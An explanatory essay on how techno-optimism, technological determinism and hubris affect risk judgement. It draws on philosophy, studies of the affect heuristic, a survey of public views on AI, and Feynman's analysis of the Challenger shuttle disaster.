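# How Attitudes toward Technological Progress Shape the Judgement of Risk

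## The three attitudes and the steps of a risk judgement

An attitude toward technological progress is a general expectation about what new technology does to the world and how far people can control it. Most people hold one before they know anything about a particular machine, drug or program, and they bring it to their judgement of whether that technology is dangerous. Philosophers, historians, psychologists and risk analysts have each studied part of this subject, and three attitudes recur in their work. Techno-optimism is the expectation that technology will do good. Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that people can adapt to it but hardly steer it. Hubris is an overestimate of how much one knows about a technology and how well one can control it. The opposite attitudes, such as a general fear of new technology, can distort a judgement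 just as much.

The three attitudes are separate beliefs, and they affect a risk judgement at different points. They are easy to confuse because a confident promoter of a new product may display all three at once.

### Techno-optimism

The philosopher John Danaher has given a systematic analysis of the optimist's position. On his definition, a techno-optimist holds that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail over the bad. An essay on the website illuminem sets out the form of argument that Danaher thinks a defender of this view must complete. It has four premises besides the definition:

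- a facts premise, which states what the present and future facts probably are;
- a value premise, which states the agreed criteria for deciding whether the good prevails;
- an evaluation premise, on which those facts, judged by those criteria, probably do amount to the good prevailing;
- a technology premise, on which technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about.

Each premise can fail separately. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, summarizing Danaher, notes that facts about the future are hard to obtain, especially 20 or 100 years ahead. People who value wilderness above income will judge the same century differently. The evaluation has to count technology's damage to mental health and the environment as well as its gains. It also has to answer what Danaher calls the treadmill critique, which starts from the observation that people get used to what technology gives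 them. Even if the good does prevail, laws or luck may have contributed more than technology.

Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are difficult to justify, and he defends a modest form based on human agency. A strong optimist trusts technology to deliver the good outcome, and so has a reason to search less hard for hazards. A modest optimist thinks people can bring about the good outcome by acting, and regards searching for hazards as one of the actions it depends on.

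Peter Königs, also a philosopher, thinks that Danaher's definition uses the wrong criterion. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never considered whether good outweighs bad in the world as a whole. On Danaher's definition, nobody could classify her without first knowing her view on that question. The definition fits single technologies even less well, since a person can be hopeful about gene editing without supposing that it will make good outweigh bad overall. Königs adds that people care about techno-optimism because they want to know whether to unleash technology, regulate it or hold it back, and to decide that they need only know whether it will make things better or worse.

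Königs also rejects simple improvement as a definition, because nobody knows a technology's effects for certain. He therefore defines an optimist as someone who finds the whole range of possible outcomes favourable, given how likely and how desirable each one is. The range is favourable if one should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. Königs imagines a technology with roughly an 80% chance of doing net good and a 20% chance of ending humanity. Someone who believes those figures thinks a good result is likely but is still a pessimist by this definition. If the benefit is worth B and the loss L, the technology's arrival is worth 0.8B − 0.2L, which is positive only if B exceeds a quarter of L, and it is hard to think of a benefit that large when the loss is human extinction. Königs admits that "favourable" is vague and that many real cases are much less clear than this one. His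 objection still shows that believing a particular technology will probably turn out well is not enough to justify optimism about it.

### Determinism and hubris

Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes determinism as the idea that technology autonomously drives history. On this view, people can only supply the conditions for the next stage and adjust to it. Some versions of the belief are much easier to defend than others. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered one when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in 2025. In his version, technology creates new options, and military and economic competition, rather than a force within the technology itself, pushes societies to take them.

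Determinists need not expect technology to make life better. Dafoe points out that some long-run trends were bad. After people took up farming, the health and welfare of the median human probably fell and stayed lower for a long time before the Industrial Revolution. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, two twentieth-century writers whom scholars often label determinists, were critics of technology. As Dotson reads them, technology comes to drive history because societies fail to scrutinise it and leave innovators and markets to sort good from bad. US senator Bernie Sanders's video lecture "AI could wipe out the working class", released in October 2025, is a more recent and looser example, discussed in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* The lecture is plainly gloomy, but it is a partial case of determinism at most, because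 Sanders never uses the word and the "could" in his title leaves room for politics to change the outcome.

Hubris concerns the judge's own powers. Psychologists study it as overconfidence, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide into overestimation (thinking one performs better than one does), overplacement (wrongly thinking one is better than others) and excessive precision (being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate). In experiments, people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks yet wrongly believe that they do worse than others; on easy tasks they underestimate their performance and wrongly believe that they do better than others. Hubris about a technology mostly combines excessive precision about how it behaves with overestimation of one's ability to control it. It also includes overplacement when a developer believes, without grounds, that it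 is more careful than its competitors.

The encyclopedia entry *Overconfidence* treats confidence as an error only when it exceeds some proper benchmark, and distinguishes overconfidence from optimism. A forecaster who is certain that a technology will ruin the world by a given date may have as much hubris as an engineer who is certain that it cannot fail. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) makes a similar point about whole societies, arguing that America's ability to create and operate vast technological systems had outrun its capacity to predict and control them. She proposes "technologies of humility", which are methods and institutional habits for dealing with what experts do not know or cannot control.

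Three imaginary people show that each attitude can occur without the other two. A vaccine researcher shows only optimism. She expects medicine to keep doing good, but she thinks a government could end her whole field by cutting its funds, and she puts wide margins of error on her predictions. A newspaper printer is a determinist and a pessimist. He believes automation will come whatever anyone does, expects it to make his town poorer, and admits he has no idea how the new machines work. The manager of a chemical plant shows only hubris. He thinks a new solvent does both good and harm and that the country could easily ban it, but he is sure, on little evidence, that it will never leak from his tanks.

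A strict determinist can hardly share Danaher's modest optimism, which depends on people's power to change the outcome. But determinism and hubris are more compatible than they seem, because a person can believe that nobody controls whether a technology arrives and also that he has perfect control of the specimen in his own laboratory.

### Risk and emerging technology

In ordinary speech a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five more specialised meanings, among them the probability of the unwanted event and the statistical expectation of its harm. The expectation has been the standard technical sense in many disciplines since an American study of reactor safety introduced it into risk analysis in 1975. To find it, an analyst multiplies the probability of each bad event by its severity and adds up the results:

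risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

An accident that would kill 200 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year thus contributes 0.2 expected deaths a year. Several philosophers object that such definitions leave out things that a risk assessment should include. The formula is still useful here because it shows what someone must supply to calculate a risk, namely a list of events and estimates of each event's probability and harm.

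For an old technology, experience provides much of this. Engineers can infer how often a familiar component fails from its long, well-documented use. For a new type of component they must rely on experts' estimates, which, according to the encyclopedia, need continuous updating much more. Emerging technologies are the extreme case. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) draws on twelve earlier studies to identify five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, a coherence that persists over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The last attribute matters most for risk and combines two problems. Uncertainty means that people can name the possible outcomes but cannot say how probable they are. When there is ambiguity, the list of outcomes is itself incomplete, because the technology's uses are still open and different groups want different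 things from it. Both problems tend to shrink as a technology matures.

Evidence about the effects of a new technology also tends to arrive late. Fischhoff (2015), in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis*, observes that people must often infer the effects of synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering long before they experience them. People judging an emerging technology therefore have few data, will wait a long time for more, and do not yet know how it will be used. They have to rely on something besides data, and a general attitude toward technology is always available.

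### Five steps, and where each attitude acts

Fischhoff writes that all forms of risk, cost and benefit analysis share the logic of breaking a complex system into manageable components. A judgement about a new technology breaks into five steps. People rarely take them in strict order, and often take some without noticing.

| Step | Question | Attitudes that act on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the hazards | What could go wrong? | Hubris |
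| Estimating probability and severity | How likely is it, and how bad? | Optimism, hubris |
| Weighing the benefits | What would people gain? | Optimism |
| Listing the options | What could anyone do about it? | Determinism |
| Assigning the burden of proof | Who must prove what? | Optimism, hubris |

If nobody identifies a hazard, assessors in effect count its risk as zero, however carefully they assess the others. Hubris makes such omissions more likely because it leads assessors to think too early that their list of hazards is complete. Conventional practice does little to prevent this. In the technocratic approach, as the STEPS Centre, a British research centre, describes it, assessors define risk by the probability and magnitude of harm, communicate the result, assess economic trade-offs, measure how the public perceives the risk and set up institutions to manage it. This sequence omits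 the first step, identifying the hazards. Jasanoff told the centre that the approach had produced "remarkable areas of blindness", meaning dangers that the experts never put on their list.

At the estimating step, optimism lowers the risk estimate, and hubris narrows the range around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which false precision alone is enough to mislead. A factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but only if the failures are independent, and one fire or one repeated maintenance mistake could disable them together. If such a common cause has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the true risk is about ten thousand times the calculated one. An engineer who relied on the calculation would be right about each valve but would overestimate how much he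 knew about the hall.

Benefits need forecasting as much as harms do, which is easy to forget because harms get most of the scrutiny. An optimist may count a hoped-for gain as if it had already been achieved, and a pessimist may leave it out. Either choice changes the comparison of benefits and harms, even though the risk estimate stays the same.

Determinism can decide the matter without changing any of these estimates, because it reduces the options people consider. Someone who believes a technology will come regardless has no reason to consider banning it, delaying it or building it differently. Only adaptation remains, so even an alarming risk estimate is of little use to them. Dotson calls the result non-decision-making, in which choices that would hurt the people who profit from present arrangements come to seem unthinkable or infeasible, so nobody formally rejects them. He traces this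 to an assumption that technology ought to do whatever it can do.

The last step is to decide who must prove what. Under permissionless innovation, a rule that Dotson examines alongside determinism, a new technology may go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. Supporters of permissionless innovation accept, to some extent, that a technology's consequences are open, so Dotson distinguishes their view from determinism. They are optimistic about innovation and very confident that people will adapt to whatever goes wrong without unreasonable harm. This confidence is hubris about repair if it goes beyond the evidence.

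### Missed hazards and false alarms

Someone judging a technology's danger can miss a hazard by treating a harmful technology as safe (a false negative, or type II error) or raise a false alarm by treating a safe one as harmful (a false positive, or type I error). With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof for harm leads to fewer false alarms but more missed hazards, and a laxer standard does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence.

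Scientists usually guard more strictly against false positives than against false negatives. Whoever claims that an effect exists has to prove it, and the standard tests of statistical significance reflect that demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry defends this standard for deciding what goes into textbooks, but denies that it must also govern decisions about practical protection. The entry argues that it would be "a strange coincidence" if both kinds of decision always required the same evidence. Its example is a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where almost everyone would rather delay a flight unnecessarily than take off with an engine that fails.

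A little algebra shows how far the balance can shift. Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, M the cost of a missed hazard and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the technology as safe has an expected cost of pM, and treating it as harmful has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Precaution is therefore the cheaper course whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a crash is 999 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the airline should ground the plane on a suspicion too weak to publish in a scientific journal. The formula also shows how two people can agree about every probability and still disagree about what to do. For a new technology, F is largely the benefits that people give up. An optimist who expects large benefits will set F high, so it is consistent for her to demand more evidence of harm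 before giving them up. If she is wrong, her mistake is about the benefits rather than the evidence of danger.

### When an attitude is an error

Hubris means having more confidence than the evidence supports, so it is an error by definition. One bad outcome does not prove hubris, because an event correctly given a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty. The fair test is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. Establishing this takes many judgements.

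Optimism and determinism are different, since either may be correct. If most technologies of some kind have done more good than harm, that is evidence about the next one, and a person who ignored it would judge worse, as would a person who ignored a bad record. Statisticians call a starting estimate based on such a record a prior. The exact rule for revising it with new evidence is to multiply the odds that the technology is harmful by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the technology is harmful to how likely it is if the technology is safe.

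Suppose an optimist puts the chance that a new chemical is seriously harmful at 1%, and a more cautious colleague puts it at 5%. A test then gives a result that is ten times as likely for a harmful chemical as for a safe one. The optimist should move to about 9% and her colleague to about 34%. After a second, independent result of the same strength, they should be at about 50% and 84%. They still disagree, but neither is biased. The optimist would be biased if she stayed at 1% after both tests, or if she ignored them because she believes chemistry has done so much good. A pessimist can also fail to update. If he starts at 50% and the chemical passes five independent tests, each of which a harmful chemical is half as likely to pass as a safe one, he should drop to about 3%.

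A general expectation therefore becomes a bias when it replaces evidence about the case, or when it does not change as that evidence arrives. How much weight it deserves at the start depends on the question being asked and on how closely the new technology resembles the old ones. A good average record gives some support to the belief that the next technology will probably do good, but much less to any figure for a rare catastrophe, and it was this figure that decided the judgement in Königs's example.

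Determinism needs the same treatment, except that it affects which options people consider rather than the probabilities they assign. Dotson notes that strict determinism would require every feasible innovation to come about, which the history of promising technologies that failed refutes. Dafoe worries about the opposite mistake. He argues that people who want to shape history do badly with a naive picture of what is possible, and may spend their effort where competition will fully offset it. Past competition is therefore a fair reason to expect that a useful technology will be hard to stop. But it cannot show whether a particular technology could arrive ten years later or in a safer form, and a determinist who declines to investigate that is using a general belief in place of evidence.

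## How liking a technology lowers the risk people see in it

People who like a technology usually see less risk in it than people who dislike it do. Some of the difference comes from what they know. Psychologists attribute another part to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which a person judges both the risk and the benefit of something from a single overall sense that it is good or bad (its "affect"). If they are right, an optimist can judge the risk to be low without considering any evidence about it.

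*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. Over the years, experience attaches pleasant and unpleasant feelings to a person's mental images of, say, nuclear power. When an interviewer asks her how risky nuclear power is, she could recall past accidents and estimate how likely and how bad the next one would be, but it is easier to consult her feelings. If they are mostly pleasant, she answers that the risk is low. Asked about benefits, she consults the same feelings and answers that the benefits are high. Because both answers come from the same feelings, her judgement of the risk falls as her judgement of the benefits rises.

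Good news about a technology's benefits should therefore make people think it is less dangerous, and bad news about its dangers should make them think it is less useful. Someone who calculated risk as expected harm would not change their estimate of the risk after hearing about benefits.

Finucane and colleagues also argue that the relation between risk and benefit should be positive rather than inverse. Very useful activities may be dangerous or safe, but societies tend to prohibit anything that is both dangerous and useless. Among the technologies still in use, the dangerous ones should therefore be somewhat more useful on average than the safe ones. This is a hypothesis, not a measurement, and cigarettes are an obvious exception.

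### The early surveys

The first large survey of how people judge the risks and benefits of technologies gives little support to the idea that they see less risk in the ones they like. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The survey found little systematic relationship between the two ratings. Later researchers nevertheless often cite it as early evidence that people think risky things less beneficial.

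Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online with 75 American adults and got the same result. Across the 30 items, perceived benefit accounted for 0.5% of the variance in perceived risk, a correlation of about +0.07. With only 30 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.30 to +0.42, which is consistent with a weak inverse relation but not a strong one. Some items fit the affect heuristic, such as vaccinations, which averaged 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, and smoking, which averaged 13 and 56. But nuclear power averaged 58 for benefit and 64 for risk, firefighting 59 and 56, and food colouring 17 for both.

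Two features of these surveys may explain the result. Different people rated risk and benefit, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Those rating risk were also instructed to judge the risk of dying, without subtracting any benefits. Most later researchers have simply asked the same person how "risky" and how "beneficial" a thing is.

The psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994) found an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which they traced to individual feelings. As Finucane and colleagues recount, people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. This was still a correlation, and there are at least two ways it could arise without feelings shaping the judgements. A person may dislike pesticides because she has concluded that they are dangerous and not much use.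 Or she may weigh risks against benefits when answering both questions, so that when she calls surgery "low risk" she means that its benefits justify its dangers.

### Two experiments

Finucane and colleagues designed their first experiment to address the net-terms explanation. They reasoned that weighing benefits against risks takes longer than consulting a feeling, so people in a hurry should rely more on feeling, and their risk and benefit ratings should become more strongly opposed. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. For 28 of them, a clock on the screen ran down in 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The pressure was mild, as hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each rating and the others about 5.5.

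The effect was clearest when the researchers compared different students' ratings of the same item. For alcoholic drinks, risk and benefit ratings were almost unrelated among students without time pressure (a correlation of +0.07) but strongly opposed among those under time pressure (−0.71). Averaged over all 23 items, the correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared each student's own ratings across items, where the average correlation was −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The groups had only 26 and 28 students, so the correlation for any single item is imprecise.

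The second experiment is more important because the researchers changed what people knew about either the risks or the benefits of a technology and measured how their judgement of the other changed. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. The researchers randomly assigned each student one type of text, which presented either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits.

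The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's accident record and its federal inspectors but did not mention benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, and also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. If a point on one scale is worth a point on the other, the balance of benefit over risk improved by 1.64 points, nearly twice the 0.87 points that the lower risk rating alone would have produced.

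The other texts mostly had similar effects. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating that a text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other rating. That correlation is based on group averages, and individual students followed the pattern much less consistently. Each student read three texts, which gave 657 trials. In about half of these, the text moved the intended rating in the intended direction. Within that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change.

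### A larger replication, and an effect that did not appear

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and technologies, registered their plans in advance and excluded anyone who guessed the hypothesis. The table shows the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating each text did not address.

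| Text | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four effects appeared, and with a sample this large they are unlikely to be due to chance. The fourth effect, that reading about low benefits would raise the judged risk, did not appear. People who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their opinion of its benefits considerably, so they had taken in the message, but they did not judge it more dangerous. If anything, they judged it very slightly safer. There were signs of this in the original experiment, where the low-benefit texts also failed to raise the judged risk of nuclear power and food preservatives.

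Efendic and colleagues suggest two reasons. News that a product is not very useful may be too dull to change how people feel about it, unlike news that it is dangerous. Or people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, and this knowledge may cancel the effect of the bad feeling. Either way, the result gives promoters of a technology an advantage, because they can make it seem safer by praising its benefits, while critics who show that the benefits are small do not make it seem more dangerous.

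### Seventy-one statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in opinions about AI. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years and asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate a random 15 each for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value (negative to positive). They averaged the ratings of each statement on a scale from −100 to +100. "AI improves our health" scored +5 for risk, +31 for benefit and +24 for value. "AI is misused by criminals" scored +68 for risk, −27 for benefit and −66 for value. Across all the statements, average risk and average benefit had a correlation of −0.52.

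The researchers also used a regression to predict each statement's average value from its average risk and benefit. Risk had a coefficient of −0.504 and benefit one of +0.710, so a statement rated 10 points riskier than another with the same benefit was valued about 5 points lower. Together the two ratings explained 96.4% of the variance in value across statements. Letting risk and benefit interact changed these results little (−0.490, +0.672 and 96.5%). The perceived likelihood of a development had almost no relation to its value.

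The figure of 96.4% describes how well perceived risk and benefit predict the average value people assign to an application of AI. It does not mean that one could predict a single person's judgement almost exactly. About 232 people rated each statement, and averaging their answers cancels most of the individual differences. Suppose an engineer thinks self-driving cars are safe but dislikes them because he enjoys driving, while a commuter thinks they are dangerous but wants one anyway. Neither fits the regression, but their differences offset each other in the statement's average.

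The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the averaging removed. Ratings of value had a standard deviation of 57.8 points, while the 71 averages have one of only about 21. The share of the variance that lies between statements is therefore

21² / 57.8² ≈ 0.13

or a little over an eighth. The 96.4% applies to that part alone. Nearly all the rest is disagreement between people about the same statement. Risk and benefit may explain much of this disagreement too, but a regression on averages cannot show whether they do.

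To compare individuals, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the statements that person saw. People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64. The researchers describe this inverse relation as a cognitive bias, but their data cannot establish that. The same regression would fit people who estimate risk and benefit separately and combine them into a judgement of value, and people who start with a feeling about AI and base all three ratings on it.

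### From correlation to bias

Some technologies are safer and more useful than others. Antibiotics, for example, are better than cigarettes on both counts, and a well-informed person would rate them that way even with no feelings about either. Correlations across technologies or applications, including the one across the 71 statements about AI, therefore don't prove bias. Comparing different people's ratings of a single technology, such as alcohol, avoids this problem because the facts about it are the same for everyone, although people may have learned different ones.

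Random assignment deals with both problems. Putting a clock on a screen does not change the facts about alcohol or what students already know about it. In both the original information experiment and its replication, people who were randomly given a text about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risk. Real differences between nuclear power and natural gas cannot explain that change.

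These experiments do not rule out reasonable inference. Someone who reads that federal inspectors monitor every nuclear plant may conclude, without relying on a feeling, that the industry is well run and that well-run plants also produce more electricity. Finucane and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping each text to one attribute. If their argument about the real world is correct, people should often infer the opposite, since a dangerous technology that society still permits is probably useful. The experiments show that people's judgements of risk and benefit depend on each other, but they do not show that the new ratings were less accurate than the old ones, because no one compared the ratings with actual accident rates.

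The net-terms explanation also remains partly plausible. The time-pressure experiment is only weak evidence against it, because the result for individual students was borderline. In the two surveys where people were told to ignore benefits when judging risk, there was no inverse relation, as one would expect if people otherwise take benefits into account when rating risk. But those surveys also had different people rate risk and benefit, so their results are not conclusive. A better test would have everyone rate both, but tell only some of them to ignore benefits when rating risk.

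People may also take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", as Efendic and colleagues point out. If someone who reads the words this way lowers her risk rating after learning about benefits, she approves of the technology more but may still expect as many accidents. None of the experiments rules this out, because in all of them people answered on a single scale that ended at "very risky". Binder, Scheufele and colleagues (2011) compared two ways of measuring public views of nanotechnology and biofuels, and concluded that a single overall question about risk or benefit can mislead researchers about what influences those views. If people were asked to estimate deaths per year instead, their answers would be harder to confuse with approval.

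Finally, the role of feeling in the affect heuristic is mostly an assumption. Neither information experiment showed that a change in one rating affected the other through a change in feeling. In the replication, Americans who reported a more pleasant mood showed a somewhat stronger inverse relation, which hints that feeling plays a role, but few people in the sample were in a bad mood.

Townsend, Spence and Knowles (2013), in *Investigating the operation of the affect heuristic*, tested whether the feeling works automatically. They gave 149 people recruited from an undergraduate mailing list the hurried rating task and reaction-time tests that measure automatic associations. Hurried ratings of risk and benefit were again negatively correlated (−0.44 for nuclear power and −0.47 for climate change). The gap between a student's two ratings was unrelated to the reaction-time results, but it correlated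 moderately with the feelings the student had reported in a questionnaire about five days earlier (0.35 for nuclear power and 0.44 for climate change). People may therefore be consulting an opinion they know they hold. However, the reaction-time tests were very unreliable, so they could easily have missed a real association.

### Does general optimism carry over?

Techno-optimism is an attitude toward technology in general, so it can lower perceived risk in this way only if it leads people to like particular technologies, such as nuclear power. The few researchers who have measured both attitudes found small effects.

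The best evidence comes from a 2016 American survey, which the US National Science Board analysed in *The Relationship between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T* (2018). Respondents used five-point scales to rate whether scientific research had done more good or harm, and how dangerous various things were. Those who rated research one point more favourably rated the danger of nuclear energy and genetically modified food about 0.2 points lower. If the relation is linear, people at opposite ends of the research scale would differ by about 0.8 points on the danger scale. For water pollution, industrial air pollution and global warming, a one-point difference in the rating of research went with a change of less than 0.01 points, so people who favoured science were not less worried about hazards in general.

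The link was slightly stronger for nanotechnology. The National Science Board suggests that people may fall back on their general attitude when a technology is new to them. If so, optimism would most affect how people judge the technologies with the least evidence. The survey cannot show which attitude came first, though, because fearing nuclear power may make someone think worse of science.

Costa-i-Font, Mossialos and Rudisill (2009), in *Optimism and the perceptions of new risks*, studied a different kind of optimism, the belief that a hazard threatens oneself less than it threatens society. In a 2002 British survey, people who were more optimistic in this sense saw less risk in climate change and genetically modified food but more in genetic testing. The result bears only indirectly on techno-optimism, because a person can hold this belief and still expect technology to do great harm.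 The researchers also measured optimism as the gap between two risk ratings, so the measure itself may produce some of the relation between optimism and perceived risk.

The German survey on AI measured "technology readiness", a person's inclination to take up new technologies and use them well, which is close to general optimism about technology. People who scored higher on it saw slightly less risk in AI, with a correlation of −0.15, or about 2% of the variance. That relation disappeared once Brauner and colleagues controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. Together, those three characteristics and technology readiness explained only about 6% of the differences in perceived risk. Higher technology readiness was still associated with greater perceived benefit. If enthusiasts for technology were judging both risk and benefit by a single good feeling, they should also have seen less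 risk.

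## How success makes builders overconfident about safety

Most people in those experiments and surveys judged technologies they knew only from the outside. The people who build a technology know far more about it, but they also watch it work, and a run of successes can mislead them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of a bad driver who speeds and tailgates, yet makes trip after trip without an accident and takes this as proof of his skill. Crashes are rare even among bad drivers, so his safe trips are weak evidence that he drives well.

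An organisation can make the same mistake. Part of a machine shows unexpected damage, but the machine still works. Engineers study the damage, conclude that it is tolerable, and write that conclusion into their rules. Next time they compare the damage with the new rule instead of the original design, so slightly worse damage also looks tolerable. As successes accumulate, the safety margin shrinks. The best-known case is the American Space Shuttle.

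### The O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded some of these rings and sometimes blown past them.

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs how NASA handled these findings. Repeatedly, engineers noticed a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review used the previous one's result as its standard, so the joint behaviour that NASA considered acceptable shifted a long way between 1977 and 1986 without the agency noticing. Vaughan named this process the "normalization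 of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one attempted fix, a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, describes how officials treated a warning as reassurance. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objects that a safety factor is meant to cover loads and flaws that engineers have not foreseen. The booster's rings were not designed to erode, and he compares them to a bridge built to bear three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the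 way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks.

Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which used a curve fitted to measurements of a similar material. Some of those measurements were twice the curve's value and others were half, so erosion to two-thirds of the radius would have been unsurprising even if the rest of the model was right. That left a factor of only 1.5 to cover every other source of error, including the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty.

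The shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet Feynman found that NASA had relaxed its standards for them in much the same way. NASA had started with a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. The FAA certified an engine for a given time only if two sample engines ran for twice that time without failure, and it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Inspectors later found cracked blades in a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although halving that time, in the spirit of the rule, would have given about 690.

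Defenders of the new limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Other people argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

Feynman attributes much of this to the launch schedule. Engineers could not always meet the original criteria in time, so officials changed the criteria, often with arguments that seemed logical, to certify flights on schedule. People also tend to underestimate how long a project will take (the planning fallacy), which makes conflicts between schedules and safety criteria more likely.

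### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. He points out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

His figures for the main engines are more detailed, and they do not divide neatly between engineers and managers.

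| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers thought failure about 33 times less likely than Marshall's engineers did. This fits the idea that people trust a machine more when they have a larger stake in it, but four estimates are too few to establish that.

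Feynman made his own estimate by counting engine failures. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 failures in the first half of that time. Engineers had probably solved many of the problems, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not yet fixed.

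Solid-fuel rockets had a much longer record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs. He thought special care might lower it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Because the shuttle had two boosters, even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

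NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote in 1985, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities, but this preference did not explain why their figure was so far from their engineers' estimate.

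### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The previous 24 had all returned safely, and it is possible to calculate how much this should have reassured anyone. Assume that every flight has the same probability p of ending in disaster and that the flights are independent, so that one flight's result reveals nothing about the next once p is known. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴, which gives

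0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.786 if p is 1 in 100

0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998 if p is 1 in 100,000

Dividing one by the other shows how strongly the record favours the managers' figure:

0.9998 / 0.786 ≈ 1.27

This is very weak evidence. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56% after the 24th. Favouring that figure by 10 to 1 would have taken about 230 safe flights.

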